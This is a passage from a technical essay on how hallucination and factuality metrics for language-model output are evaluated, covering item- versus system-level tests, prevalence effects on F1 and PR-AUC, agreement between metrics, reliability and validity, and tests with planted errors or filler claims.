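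| PR-AUC | What share of flags is right, averaged over hit rates? | The prevalence |
| Balanced accuracy | How often is the verdict right, if both kinds of answer count equally? | 0.5 |
| Overlap of flagged items | Do two metrics flag the same answers? | Depends on how many each flags |

### Single answers or whole systems

*TRUE* argues for testing metrics on individual texts, because people use them to filter outputs and clean training data, and both uses require a yes-or-no decision about each text. A correlation across systems doesn't show how many hallucinated texts a metric will catch or how many sound ones it will reject. *TRUE* therefore reduces all human labels to two classes. Two classes may discard too much detail for long texts. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, found that fine-grained scores evaluated metrics more reliably than binary labels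 on summaries of long documents.

Many users, however, only want to compare systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that item-level tests count a judge's errors but ignore which systems the errors fall on. Suppose systems A and B give the same number of answers, and A hallucinates in 20% of them and B in 15%. Metric 1 catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, whichever system wrote them. Metric 2 catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% for system B, but it catches only 60% and wrongly flags 1% for system A, which copies its source's wording. Metric 2 makes fewer errors overall, but it flags about 13% of A's answers and 18% of B's, so it wrongly ranks A as the better system, while metric 1 ranks the two correctly.

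| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single answers | 88% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Estimated rate for A (true rate 20%) | 24.0% | 12.8% |
| Estimated rate for B (true rate 15%) | 20.5% | 17.8% |

Metric 2 is at least as good on single answers, but it ranks the systems the wrong way round.

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges on 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions. They compared each judge's ranking of the systems with Chatbot Arena's, where users vote between two anonymous answers. The best judge reached a τ of 0.83, but judges that were better at judging single answers were not always better at ranking systems. The scores for judging single answers came from a separate benchmark with slightly different prompts, so part of the mismatch may have other causes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar mismatch in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM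 System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*.

Gao and colleagues also found that automatic rankings became much worse when the systems were of similar quality. This is a serious weakness of system-level correlations, because most real comparisons are between similar systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated ROUGE's correlation with human judgments using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small margins common in practice, and their best estimate was close to zero. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding systems of very different quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

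In research on search engines, even worthless labels have come with a high system-level correlation. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) tested ways to fill in missing judgments of whether a document is relevant to a query. Assuming that the unjudged documents were irrelevant gave an agreement of −0.34 with people on single items, which is worse than chance, but a correlation of 0.70 on the ranking of systems. The documents that people had already judged may account for much of that correlation.

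A recent study suggests that item-level results are still informative about rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, each with a human vote for one of the two. The two judges with the highest kappas, 0.30 and 0.27, both ranked the systems with a τ of 0.89. The judges with kappas of 0.22 and 0.20 both had a τ of 0.67, and the judge with a kappa of 0.05 had a τ of 0.17. All five kappas are low, partly because the judges could declare ties but the sample contained no human votes for a tie, so every tie counted as a disagreement.

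Random errors average out over many answers, so a judge with a kappa of 0.30 can still rank systems well, but a bias towards one system does not average out. In Han and Kim's study, the two best judges needed only 25 verdicts per pair of systems to reproduce the human winner in 22 of 23 pairs. The worst judge could not reliably reproduce the human winner in 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested. The human votes concerned general preference, so the numbers themselves may not carry over to hallucination.

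A metric used to filter outputs therefore needs to be tested on individual items, and one used to compare systems needs its estimated rate checked for each system. A rank correlation is a poor substitute for that check when there are few systems. Godbole and Jia consider such correlations unreliable for their data, which has at most six systems per dataset. A metric that ranked six systems at random would reach a τ of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time.

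Item-level statistics can mislead in a similar way when a test set mixes sources. In the data of Pagnoni and colleagues, errors were far more common in the XSum summaries than in those from CNN/DM. A rule that flagged every XSum summary and passed every CNN/DM summary would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.51 with the labels and an AUROC of about 0.77. BERTScore's AUROC of 0.843 in *TRUE*, on a mixture of the same two sources, is much less impressive compared with 0.77 than with the 0.5 expected from chance.

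### How a constant label earns a good score

In the comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, UniEval consistency got a weighted F1 of 0.75 on Begin CMU, close to Critic's 0.77, although it flagged all but one of the replies. The score follows from the prevalence alone. Call the prevalence p. A metric that flags everything has a hit rate of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 on the hallucinated label is 2p/(1 + p). It never passes a sound reply, so its F1 on the other label is 0. Weighting the two by how common they are gives:

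Weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p²/(1 + p)

About 83% of the Begin CMU replies were hallucinated, so the formula gives 2 × 0.83²/1.83, or 0.75. On Begin TC, where the share was about 82%, it gives 0.74. UniEval consistency, K-BertScore and the ensemble each flagged all but one of the 3,805 replies there and scored 0.74, above the judge's 0.71.

Other statistics easily distinguish the rules from the metrics. The balanced accuracy and kappa values in the table below are approximate because they are inferred from the published label counts and accuracies.

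| Data | Metric | Share flagged | Weighted F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | Flag everything | 100% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Begin CMU | Critic | 96% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Begin CMU | Judge | 73% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Begin TC | Flag everything | 100% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Begin TC | Critic | 97% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Begin TC | Judge | 52% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.3 |

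On Begin TC, the judge comes last by weighted F1 but clearly first by the other two measures. It missed many hallucinated replies, but it was the only one of the three that could recognise sound replies. Critic's respectable scores on these two sets come almost entirely from flagging nearly everything as hallucinated.

Kulkarni and colleagues compare these scores with a random baseline of 0.50 to 0.56. Flagging half of the replies at random does score 0.56 at a prevalence of 83%, but that baseline is too easy to beat. A better baseline gives every reply the same label, whichever label scores higher, and here it scores 0.75.

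Tuning the cut-offs for weighted F1 probably made the problem worse. *TRUE* instead tunes its cut-offs on √(hit rate × share of sound texts passed), which is 0 when every text gets the same label.

Plain accuracy has the same weakness, which has affected an argument about AUROC. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, argues that AUROC is too optimistic because users must eventually choose a cut-off. To simulate this choice, Opitz set each metric's cut-off for each of nine *TRUE* datasets using labels from the other eight. The large entailment classifier had the best average AUROC, but Q² had the best average accuracy, 75.0% against 74.0%.

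That change of winner depends on a single dataset, a set of XSum summaries of which 89.8% are hallucinated. BLEU comes second in accuracy there with 89.8%, the same as flagging every summary, but its AUROC is 0.493, so it ranks the summaries no better than chance. The entailment classifier has the best AUROC on this dataset (0.779) but comes tenth in accuracy, with 73.6%. Without this dataset, the classifier's average accuracy is 74.1%, ahead of Q² at 73.6%.

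Opitz's general point still holds, and another dataset in the same study illustrates it better. On SummEval, where 81.6% of the summaries are sound, the learned metric BLEURT has an AUROC of 0.667 but an accuracy of only 18.4%. The cut-off, which came from the other datasets, evidently made it flag every summary. AUROC shows whether some cut-off could work, but a user also needs to know whether the one in use works.

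### The chance level of PR-AUC

If a metric assigns scores at random, the answers it flags at any cut-off are a random sample of all the answers, so the expected share of hallucinated ones among them is the prevalence, p. Precision is therefore p at every hit rate, and the area under the precision-recall curve is also p. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the same result, with a chance level of 0.5 for balanced data but 0.09 when there are ten negative items for each positive one. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) shows that random predictions reach about 0.90 when 90% of the items are positive.

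Kulkarni and colleagues state a chance level of 0.50 for all their data. This is correct for HaluEval, which they balanced, but the chance level for the three parts of Begin should be about 0.83, 0.82 and 0.61 if the hallucinated replies are the positive class, as they are in the paper's label counts. The best PR-AUC on Begin CMU, Q²'s 0.73, looks like a modest success against a chance level of 0.50 but is worse than random scores if the level is 0.83. On Begin TC, all four metrics with a PR-AUC also fall below chance, and on Begin WoW only the ensemble exceeds it, with 0.96.

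A chance level of 0.50 would be correct throughout if the researchers had computed the area once for each label and taken a simple average, since the chance level would then be the average of p and 1 − p, which is always 0.5. They don't describe doing this. Until it is clear whether they did, I would not treat any of the Begin areas as evidence that a metric works.

Researchers disagree about whether PR-AUC is a good choice for rare errors. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision-recall plots for imbalanced data because precision shows what a user will experience. If a metric has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, 89% of its flags are correct when half the answers are hallucinated, but only 47% are when a tenth are hallucinated. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject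 the common claim that PR-AUC is generally better for comparing models on such data, and show that PR-AUC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive labels are more frequent.

AUROC is safer for comparing results across datasets because its chance level stays at 0.5. It can still be noisy when one class is small. In simulations by Hermary and colleagues, a lucky run of random predictions could reach an AUROC of about 0.75. Anyone who will read the flagged answers should also ask for the precision at the cut-off that will be used, measured on data with a realistic proportion of hallucinations.

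### Why two good metrics can disagree

Metrics also agree less when hallucinations are rare. For example, suppose two metrics score 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and each has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose also that their errors are independent once we know whether an answer is hallucinated.

Each metric flags 80 hallucinated answers and 90 sound ones, 170 in total. Both metrics flag 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 of the hallucinated answers and 0.1 × 0.1 × 900 = 9 of the sound ones, 73 in total. At least one metric flags 170 + 170 − 73 = 267 answers, so both metrics flag only 73/267, or 27%, of the answers flagged by either.

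The two metrics agree on the 73 answers that both flag and the 733 that neither flags, so pₒ is 0.806. By chance they would agree on 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.718 of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.718)/(1 − 0.718) = 0.31.

The next table repeats the calculation with the same two metrics and 500 hallucinated answers.

| | 100 hallucinated | 500 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per metric | 170 | 450 |
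| Shared flags | 73 | 325 |
| Overlap | 27% | 57% |
| Same verdict | 81% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The metrics have not changed, but overlap doubles and kappa rises by more than half. The percentage of identical verdicts falls because fewer answers are easy cases that both metrics pass.

The low overlap that Godbole and Jia found between Bespoke-7B and GPT-4-turbo is roughly what one should expect from metrics of their quality. Two metrics that correctly judge 77% of supported claims and the same share of unsupported ones, with independent errors, would have an overlap of only 31% if a fifth of the claims were unsupported, and 48% if half were. An overlap below 50% is still a problem for a developer who relies on one metric's list of flagged claims, but it isn't a sign that the two metrics measure different things.

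Comparing two metrics' errors is a better way to find out whether they make the same mistakes than comparing their verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gives each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every other item, then correlates these lists. Kohli avoids kappa here because it reflects prevalence as well as dependence between judges. In the example with 100 hallucinated answers, the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.01, which correctly shows that they are almost unrelated. The method's drawback is that it needs human labels.

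### What disagreement rules out

Without any labels, the correlation between two metrics still limits how good they can both be. Subtract the mean from each set of scores and scale the results to length one. Each set is then a vector, and the Pearson correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If metric 1 is at an angle a from the human scores and metric 2 is at an angle b, the angle between the metrics can't exceed a + b. Since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, it follows that:

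r₁₂ ≥ r₁ₕ r₂ₕ − √((1 − r₁ₕ²)(1 − r₂ₕ²))

If two metrics correlate with people at r₁ₕ and r₂ₕ on the same items, their correlation with each other, r₁₂, must be at least r₁ₕr₂ₕ − √((1 − r₁ₕ²)(1 − r₂ₕ²)). Two metrics that each correlate at 0.9 with people must therefore correlate at 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 or more with each other. If the metrics are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with people can't add up to more than 1, so the two correlations can't both be above 0.71. A correlation of −0.3 between the metrics lowers that limit to 0.59. The same bound holds for Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r on ranks.

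The weak correlations between metrics that Kulkarni and colleagues report are informative even for answers that nobody labelled, because two uncorrelated metrics cannot both follow human judgment closely. If five metrics were all uncorrelated with one another, their average correlation with human judgment could be at most 0.45, and the maximum falls further as more such metrics are added.

The bound describes the most favourable case, and ordinary metrics will be well below it. If two metrics' errors are independent given the truth, as in the example above, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with the truth. Each metric in that example correlates at 0.56 with the true labels, so they correlate with each other at 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31. Given that 0.31, the bound alone would allow both metrics to correlate with the true labels as highly as 0.81.

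### Noise in the human scores

How far errors in the human scores lower a metric's correlation depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to noise. If the noise in the metric and the noise in the human scores are unrelated:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human scores)

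Noise in human ratings lowers a metric's observed correlation with them, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect metric would have an observed correlation of only √0.6 = 0.77. A metric with an observed correlation of 0.70 would then be close to the maximum, though it might look mediocre to a reader who expects the maximum to be 1.

Averaging the scores of several annotators makes them more reliable. If one annotator's scores have a reliability of R, the average of k equally good annotators has a reliability of kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). For three annotators with a reliability of 0.6 each, the average has a reliability of 0.82, which raises the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the human scores from 0.77 to 0.90.

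Noise in the human labels probably explains little of the metrics' poor results in a study by Pagnoni and colleagues. Their three annotators agreed on whether a sentence was factual with a kappa of 0.58. If that is the reliability of one annotator, a metric's correlation with the three annotators' combined judgments can be at most about 0.90. The best metric had a partial correlation of 0.27, and dividing by that ceiling raises it only to 0.30. The calculation is rough because they measured agreement on sentences and correlation on summaries, but the labels would have to be far noisier for noise to explain the low correlation.

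The correction also fails if people and metrics make the same mistakes. A hurried annotator may pass a false summary because its wording resembles the article's, and a word-overlap metric will pass it for much the same reason. This shared error raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the ceiling inflates it further.

### Agreement without accuracy

A high correlation between metrics may only mean that they share a shortcut. The bound on correlations also holds when answer length replaces the human scores. If two detectors each correlate at 0.89 with length, as Eigenscore did for Mistral's answers, they must correlate at 0.58 or more with each other, even if neither can detect hallucinations. Copied wording can also raise the correlation between trained checkers and judges, since Godbole and Jia found that all of them were more likely to pass it.

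An extreme case is a metric that gives nearly every reply the same label. On Begin CMU and Begin TC, Kulkarni and colleagues found that UniEval consistency and K-BertScore were both correct on more than 80% of the same replies. Both metrics had flagged nearly every reply, so both were correct on the hallucinated ones. For the same reason, they also overlapped heavily with Critic and the judge, which the paper calls a mirage of success.

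Kohli measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it, or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.39. The number of independent votes to which k judges with an average error correlation of φ are equivalent is:

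effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The test resembles what an entailment-based hallucination metric does, but the judges' errors could be more or less correlated on real model output.

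Han and Kim found a similar pattern in their preference data. On pairs where none of the three judges, each from a different company, declared a tie, all three contradicted the human vote 15.8% of the time. The figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But each pair had only one human vote, and a voter with unusual preferences would make every competent judge look wrong at once, so the difference can't be attributed to shared bias alone.

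Their results for whole systems are less ambiguous, because individual odd votes average out. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each identified the human favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner. Checking these two judges against each other caught no errors, because both were wrong about the same pair. Checking either of them against the weakest judge, GPT-6 Luna, removed most of Luna's errors but gave a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a user who saw two judges agree would not know whether the check had removed errors or missed one that both judges made.

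## The properties a hallucination metric should have

A metric can match human labels on one test set without being good at detecting hallucinations, for example by flagging nearly every answer when most are hallucinated. Researchers have therefore proposed properties that a metric should have on any data. An influential early list has five properties, and most later proposals respond to a particular failure, such as metrics that rewarded empty phrases or misjudged some systems more than others. Some of the properties conflict, so users have to decide which ones matter for their task.

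### GO FIGURE's five conditions

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, proposed five conditions for metrics that score how faithful a summary is to its source:

- Boundedness: every score should lie between a lower and an upper bound. A score means little on its own, and the bounds give the user two points of comparison. The test uses a random summary from the dataset as the lower bound and the reference summary as the upper bound.
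- Sensitivity: the score should fall as errors increase. A metric can stay within its bounds and still rate a mostly false summary above a nearly correct one. The test plants errors in reference summaries and computes Pearson's correlation between the number of errors and the average score, which should be close to −1.
- Robustness: the metric should react to all common types of error, or it will miss many of the errors that models make. The test repeats the sensitivity analysis for different types.
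- Generality: the other conditions should hold for different kinds of text, because success on one kind may not carry over. The test repeats the analysis on several datasets.
- Human correlation: the scores should correlate with human judgments of factuality, which Gabriel and colleagues treat as the gold standard. This test needs labelled summaries written by a model.

For a document D and a metric M, boundedness means that any summary S should satisfy

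M(D, random summary) ≤ M(D, S) ≤ M(D, reference)

Taken literally, the upper bound is too strict, because a summary copied from the article could deserve a higher score than the reference. Gabriel and colleagues also expect an empty summary to score about 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an empty summary contains nothing false, so a metric that gives it 0 measures something besides hallucination.

### What the experiment found

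Gabriel and colleagues tested ten scores: four versions of ROUGE, BERTScore, two versions each of SummaQA and BLANC, and FEQA. SummaQA generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, while FEQA does the reverse. BLANC hides words in the source and measures how much the summary helps a model guess them.

They took 500 reference summaries from each of XSum, CNN/DM and SAMSum, a collection of written conversations, and planted up to one, two or three errors in each summary. Some were entity errors, such as a wrong name, place or pronoun. Others were non-entity errors, which negate a verb or replace a describing word with its opposite. The table shows average scores on XSum, where every metric compared the summary with the source article.

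| Metric and error type | Random summary | Reference | Up to 1 error | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA, entity | 1.18 | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | −1.00 |
| FEQA, non-entity | 1.18 | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | −1.00 |
| BERTScore, entity | 80.08 | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | −1.00 |
| ROUGE-L, entity | 4.94 | 9.32 | 9.22 | 9.16 | 9.10 | −1.00 |
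| ROUGE-L, non-entity | 4.94 | 9.32 | 9.42 | 9.49 | 9.55 | +1.00 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both rose as non-entity errors increased and ended above the score of the undamaged reference, so they failed on both sensitivity and boundedness. This is probably because negating a verb adds words such as "not", which most articles contain, so the damaged summary shares more words with its source. Both scores also rose very slightly on CNN/DM, but they fell, as they should, on SAMSum, where the sources are short conversations.

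Most of the other correlations were close to −1.00, but each comes from just three averages, and three numbers that fall in roughly equal steps always have a correlation close to −1, however small the steps. BERTScore and FEQA both have a correlation of −1.00, yet with up to three entity errors, BERTScore fell only 15% of the way from the reference summary's score to the random summary's, while FEQA fell 45%.

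The correlation also does not reveal a weakness in robustness. FEQA lost only 7% of that distance with non-entity errors, though the correlation was again −1.00. The most heavily damaged summaries contained fewer errors than the label suggests, averaging 1.6 entity errors or 1.3 non-entity errors. Per error, FEQA still lost about five times as much for entity errors as for non-entity errors.

Three points are also too few to rule out chance. If a metric's three averages were pure noise, the correlation would be −0.9 or lower about one time in seven. A correlation from three points must be beyond ±0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

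Gabriel and colleagues then labelled 250 model-written summaries from XSum and 250 from SAMSum. The strongest of the 20 correlations with the human labels was −0.17, for BERTScore on XSum. On SAMSum, BERTScore's correlation was +0.03. FEQA's correlation was −1.00 on planted errors in XSum but +0.04 on real ones. Only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

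Part of this gap is due to averaging. Suppose each error lowers a metric's score by one point, but the scores of equally accurate summaries have a standard deviation of 10 points because the summaries differ in length, topic and wording. For individual summaries with one, two or three errors, the correlation between score and number of errors would be about −0.08. Averaging the scores of the same 500 summaries at each error level would cancel out those differences and bring the correlation close to −1. The planted-error test shows whether a score falls when errors are added to a given summary, but a user usually needs to know which of two different summaries contains more errors.

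Noise in the labels probably explains less. In a trial on 30 XSum summaries, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for three annotators and 0.44 for two. One annotator labelled the rest. If those figures measure the labels' reliability, correcting for noise strengthens the best correlation only from −0.17 to about −0.3.

A test with planted errors can therefore expose a bad metric, but passing it doesn't show that a metric is good. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which failed on planted errors in XSum, also had very weak correlations with the wrong sign on real XSum summaries. FEQA failed on the real summaries despite passing the planted test. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that human-labelled data are still necessary.

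### Requirements prompted by later failures

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six newer metrics, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge. Some metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after real errors were corrected, so Ramprasad and Wallace want scores to be stable when only the wording changes. Most of the trained metrics also gave summaries higher scores when a meaningless phrase, such as "the document discusses", was added. Ramprasad and Wallace attribute this to the metrics treating all content as equally important, and recommend giving more weight to a summary's central content. They also recommend test sets with several versions of each summary that differ in the severity of their errors.

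A metric should also work where surface clues are misleading. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from features like word overlap, then called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones, which suggests that they rely partly on the same clues. Some of the drop may come from wrong human labels, because a confident, correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong.

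A language-model judge must base its verdicts on the source, even when the source contradicts what the judge learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with documents altered to support false claims. The GPT-4o-mini judge preferred a true but unsupported summary to a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it preferred a false, unsupported summary to a true, supported one in 0.2% of cases. The judge was usually right, but mistakes of the first kind will be more common where sources are fictional, outdated or newer than the judge's training data.

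Godbole and Jia want developers to show that a metric's hit rate and false alarm rate are stable across datasets. For both Bespoke-7B and GPT-4-turbo, the hit rate and the share of sound claims correctly passed differed by more than 20 points on 7 of 14 datasets. Users therefore can't assume that the error rates on one dataset will hold on another. Godbole and Jia also ask developers to report the difference between the estimated and true hallucination rates, for whole datasets and for each system, because the metrics they tested overstated some rates and understated others.

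Gharsallah and colleagues mainly require a metric to order answers by the severity of their errors. A metric can detect errors in two answers without showing which answer is worse, and earlier tests mostly checked only for detection or counted errors. Gharsallah and colleagues test metrics on five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to a badly corrupted text.

However, this design makes it hard to separate severity from the number of errors. Each version keeps the previous version's errors and adds more, and each new group of errors involves both important and unimportant facts. A metric that only counted errors could therefore rank all five versions correctly. A test of severity alone would have to compare, for example, a medical leaflet that gives ten times the correct dose with one that gets three street names wrong.

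Gharsallah and colleagues also point out that a metric can reliably track a decline in accuracy even if filler easily distorts its scores. They conclude that a full evaluation needs both kinds of test.

### Counting only informative claims

A model can raise its score on a claim-by-claim pipeline by adding obviously true statements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. In a more realistic case, a biography with eight claims, four of them supported, scores 50%. Adding 12 obvious truths raises the score to 80%, with 16 of 20 claims supported, although the biography still contains the same number of false claims.

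Their remedy, Core, selects claims after the pipeline has split the text and before it checks them:

1. A person or a language model lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists".
2. An entailment model estimates how probable each claim is, given those statements. The claim's weight is −log P(claim | obvious statements), so "X breathes" has a weight near zero and "X played for AC Milan" has a high one.
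3. An algorithm chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim entails another. A claim and its paraphrase therefore count only once.
4. The pipeline checks the chosen claims as usual.

The weights also discourage a model from listing every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, an ordinary pipeline can split this into two claims and mark one as correct. Core keeps the combined claim and gives it no credit because it is impossible.

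To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write uninformative or repetitive biographies: Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

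Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored far above Mistral's normal ones. Core removed this advantage and lowered the score of Mistral's normal biographies by only about four points. But on medical questions, with a different pipeline, Core lowered Mistral's normal score from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without Core are not comparable.

A Core score also can't be turned into a hallucination rate. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 0.7% because they contained almost nothing that was both informative and correct, not because 99.3% of their content was false. The pipeline found support for 82% of their claims. Jiang and colleagues tested how Core behaves on text designed to inflate scores, but not whether it agrees better with human labels.

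### Reliability

Measurement theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, offers a more systematic way to think about these failures. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied it to metrics for generated text in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: A Framework for Analyzing NLG Evaluation Metrics using Measurement Theory* (not the paper by Kulkarni and colleagues with the same main title). They distinguish random errors, which average out over repeated measurements and make a metric less reliable, from systematic errors, which don't average out and make it less valid.

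Xiao and colleagues measure reliability in two ways. Stability is the correlation between two runs of a metric on the same outputs. ROUGE always gives the same result, but a language-model judge may not. Consistency is the degree to which different texts in a test set agree about which models are better. They measure it with Cronbach's alpha:

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − Σⱼ Var(Yⱼ) / Var(X))

Here J is the number of texts, Yⱼ is a model's score on text j, X is its total score, and the variances are taken across models. If the same models do well on every text, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the variances of the single scores, and α approaches 1. If different models do well on different texts, α is close to 0.

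Reliability above 0.9 is conventionally considered good. Xiao and colleagues tested 16 kinds of metric on summaries from 17 models, and the stability of some judge-based metrics fell below 0.9. They recommend averaging several runs of an unstable metric and using more texts for an inconsistent one.

We can also use reliability to estimate how large a difference between two models' scores must be before it is unlikely to be noise. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation across models multiplied by √(1 − reliability). For METEOR, a word-matching metric, this was 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966) = 0.07. A difference contains the errors of both scores, so if the errors are independent, its standard error is 0.10, and differences of up to about 0.2 could easily be noise. Xiao and colleagues consider only differences below 0.07 to be of limited interest, which is too low a threshold.

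Whether a metric reaches 0.9 also depends on the models tested, because its reliability, like the correlations between rankings, is higher when the models are very different. A metric that reaches 0.9 on a mixed group may be unreliable for comparing two versions of the same model.

### Validity

A reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing. A word count gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure hallucination. Convergent validity means that a metric agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less strongly with measures of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) combines the two in the rule that measures of the same ability should correlate, and should do so more strongly than measures of different abilities.

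G-Eval, a language-model judge with a separate prompt for each quality of a summary, did poorly on discriminant validity in Xiao and colleagues' study. With GPT-4 as the judge, its coherence scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.65 with expert ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with both fluency and relevance ratings. The gap is only about seven of the 136 pairs of models, but the scores clearly weren't specific to coherence. SummaQA responded only to consistency, the dataset's term for faithfulness. For that reason, Xiao and colleagues prefer it as a measure of faithfulness, even though G-Eval agreed slightly better with the experts.

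Some correlation between a hallucination metric and fluency is acceptable, because models that write well may also make fewer errors. The experts' own ratings give a realistic standard for how much. A single expert's ratings of faithfulness and fluency had a τ of 0.44 to 0.52, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 between different experts' ratings of faithfulness. A metric whose τ with fluency is well above 0.52 is probably rewarding good style.

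The internal-state scores that Yeats and colleagues studied respond to caution as well as to hallucination. When the researchers inserted words like "probably" or "maybe" into correct answers about multiplication, all three scores distinguished these from the plain answers with an AUROC of 0.99. For answers with a badly wrong number, the AUROC was only 0.86 to 0.92. Someone using such a score could therefore flag honest uncertainty more readily than a confident mistake.

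Low correlation between two measures is harder to interpret. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly. They note that one benchmark may be invalid, or both may be valid but define the concept differently. The same explanations are possible when a faithfulness metric and a factuality metric disagree.

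High correlation can also mislead. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Two judges with similar prompts may likewise agree because they share a method, so comparing a judge with a trained checker is a better test of convergent validity.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues used similar ideas to evaluate hallucination benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. In *Measuring the Measurers* (2024), they ran each benchmark twice, ran it again with reworded prompts, and compared its results with human evaluation. The table gives the correlations for three existing benchmarks and their own, HQH.

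| Benchmark | Task and scoring | Repeated test | Reworded test | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes-or-no questions, accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions, share of invented objects | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Open questions, judge gives a grade | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| HQH | Open questions, judge checks the answer and counts extra errors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

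POPE was almost perfectly repeatable, but its results changed a great deal when Yan and colleagues negated the questions, which reversed the correct answers. Some models tend to say "yes" whatever the question. One of them, Otter, said "yes" to 76% of the original questions and 80% of the negated ones, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. POPE's close agreement with people shows only that it marked the original answers correctly, and those answers still depended on how the questions were phrased.

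Captions were sensitive to phrasing for a different reason. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", one model's average caption shrank from 105 words to 10, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. A comparison of hallucination rates should therefore use several phrasings of the prompt and report the length of the answers.

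### Where the properties conflict

A metric can be stable simply because it is insensitive. One that gives every text the same score is perfectly reliable, and rewording or filler never changes its scores. QuestEval, one of the metrics in Ramprasad and Wallace's study, gave summaries no meaningfully better scores after people corrected their errors, so the fact that some harmless edits also leave its scores unchanged is not evidence of quality. Any test of stability has to include real corrections for comparison.

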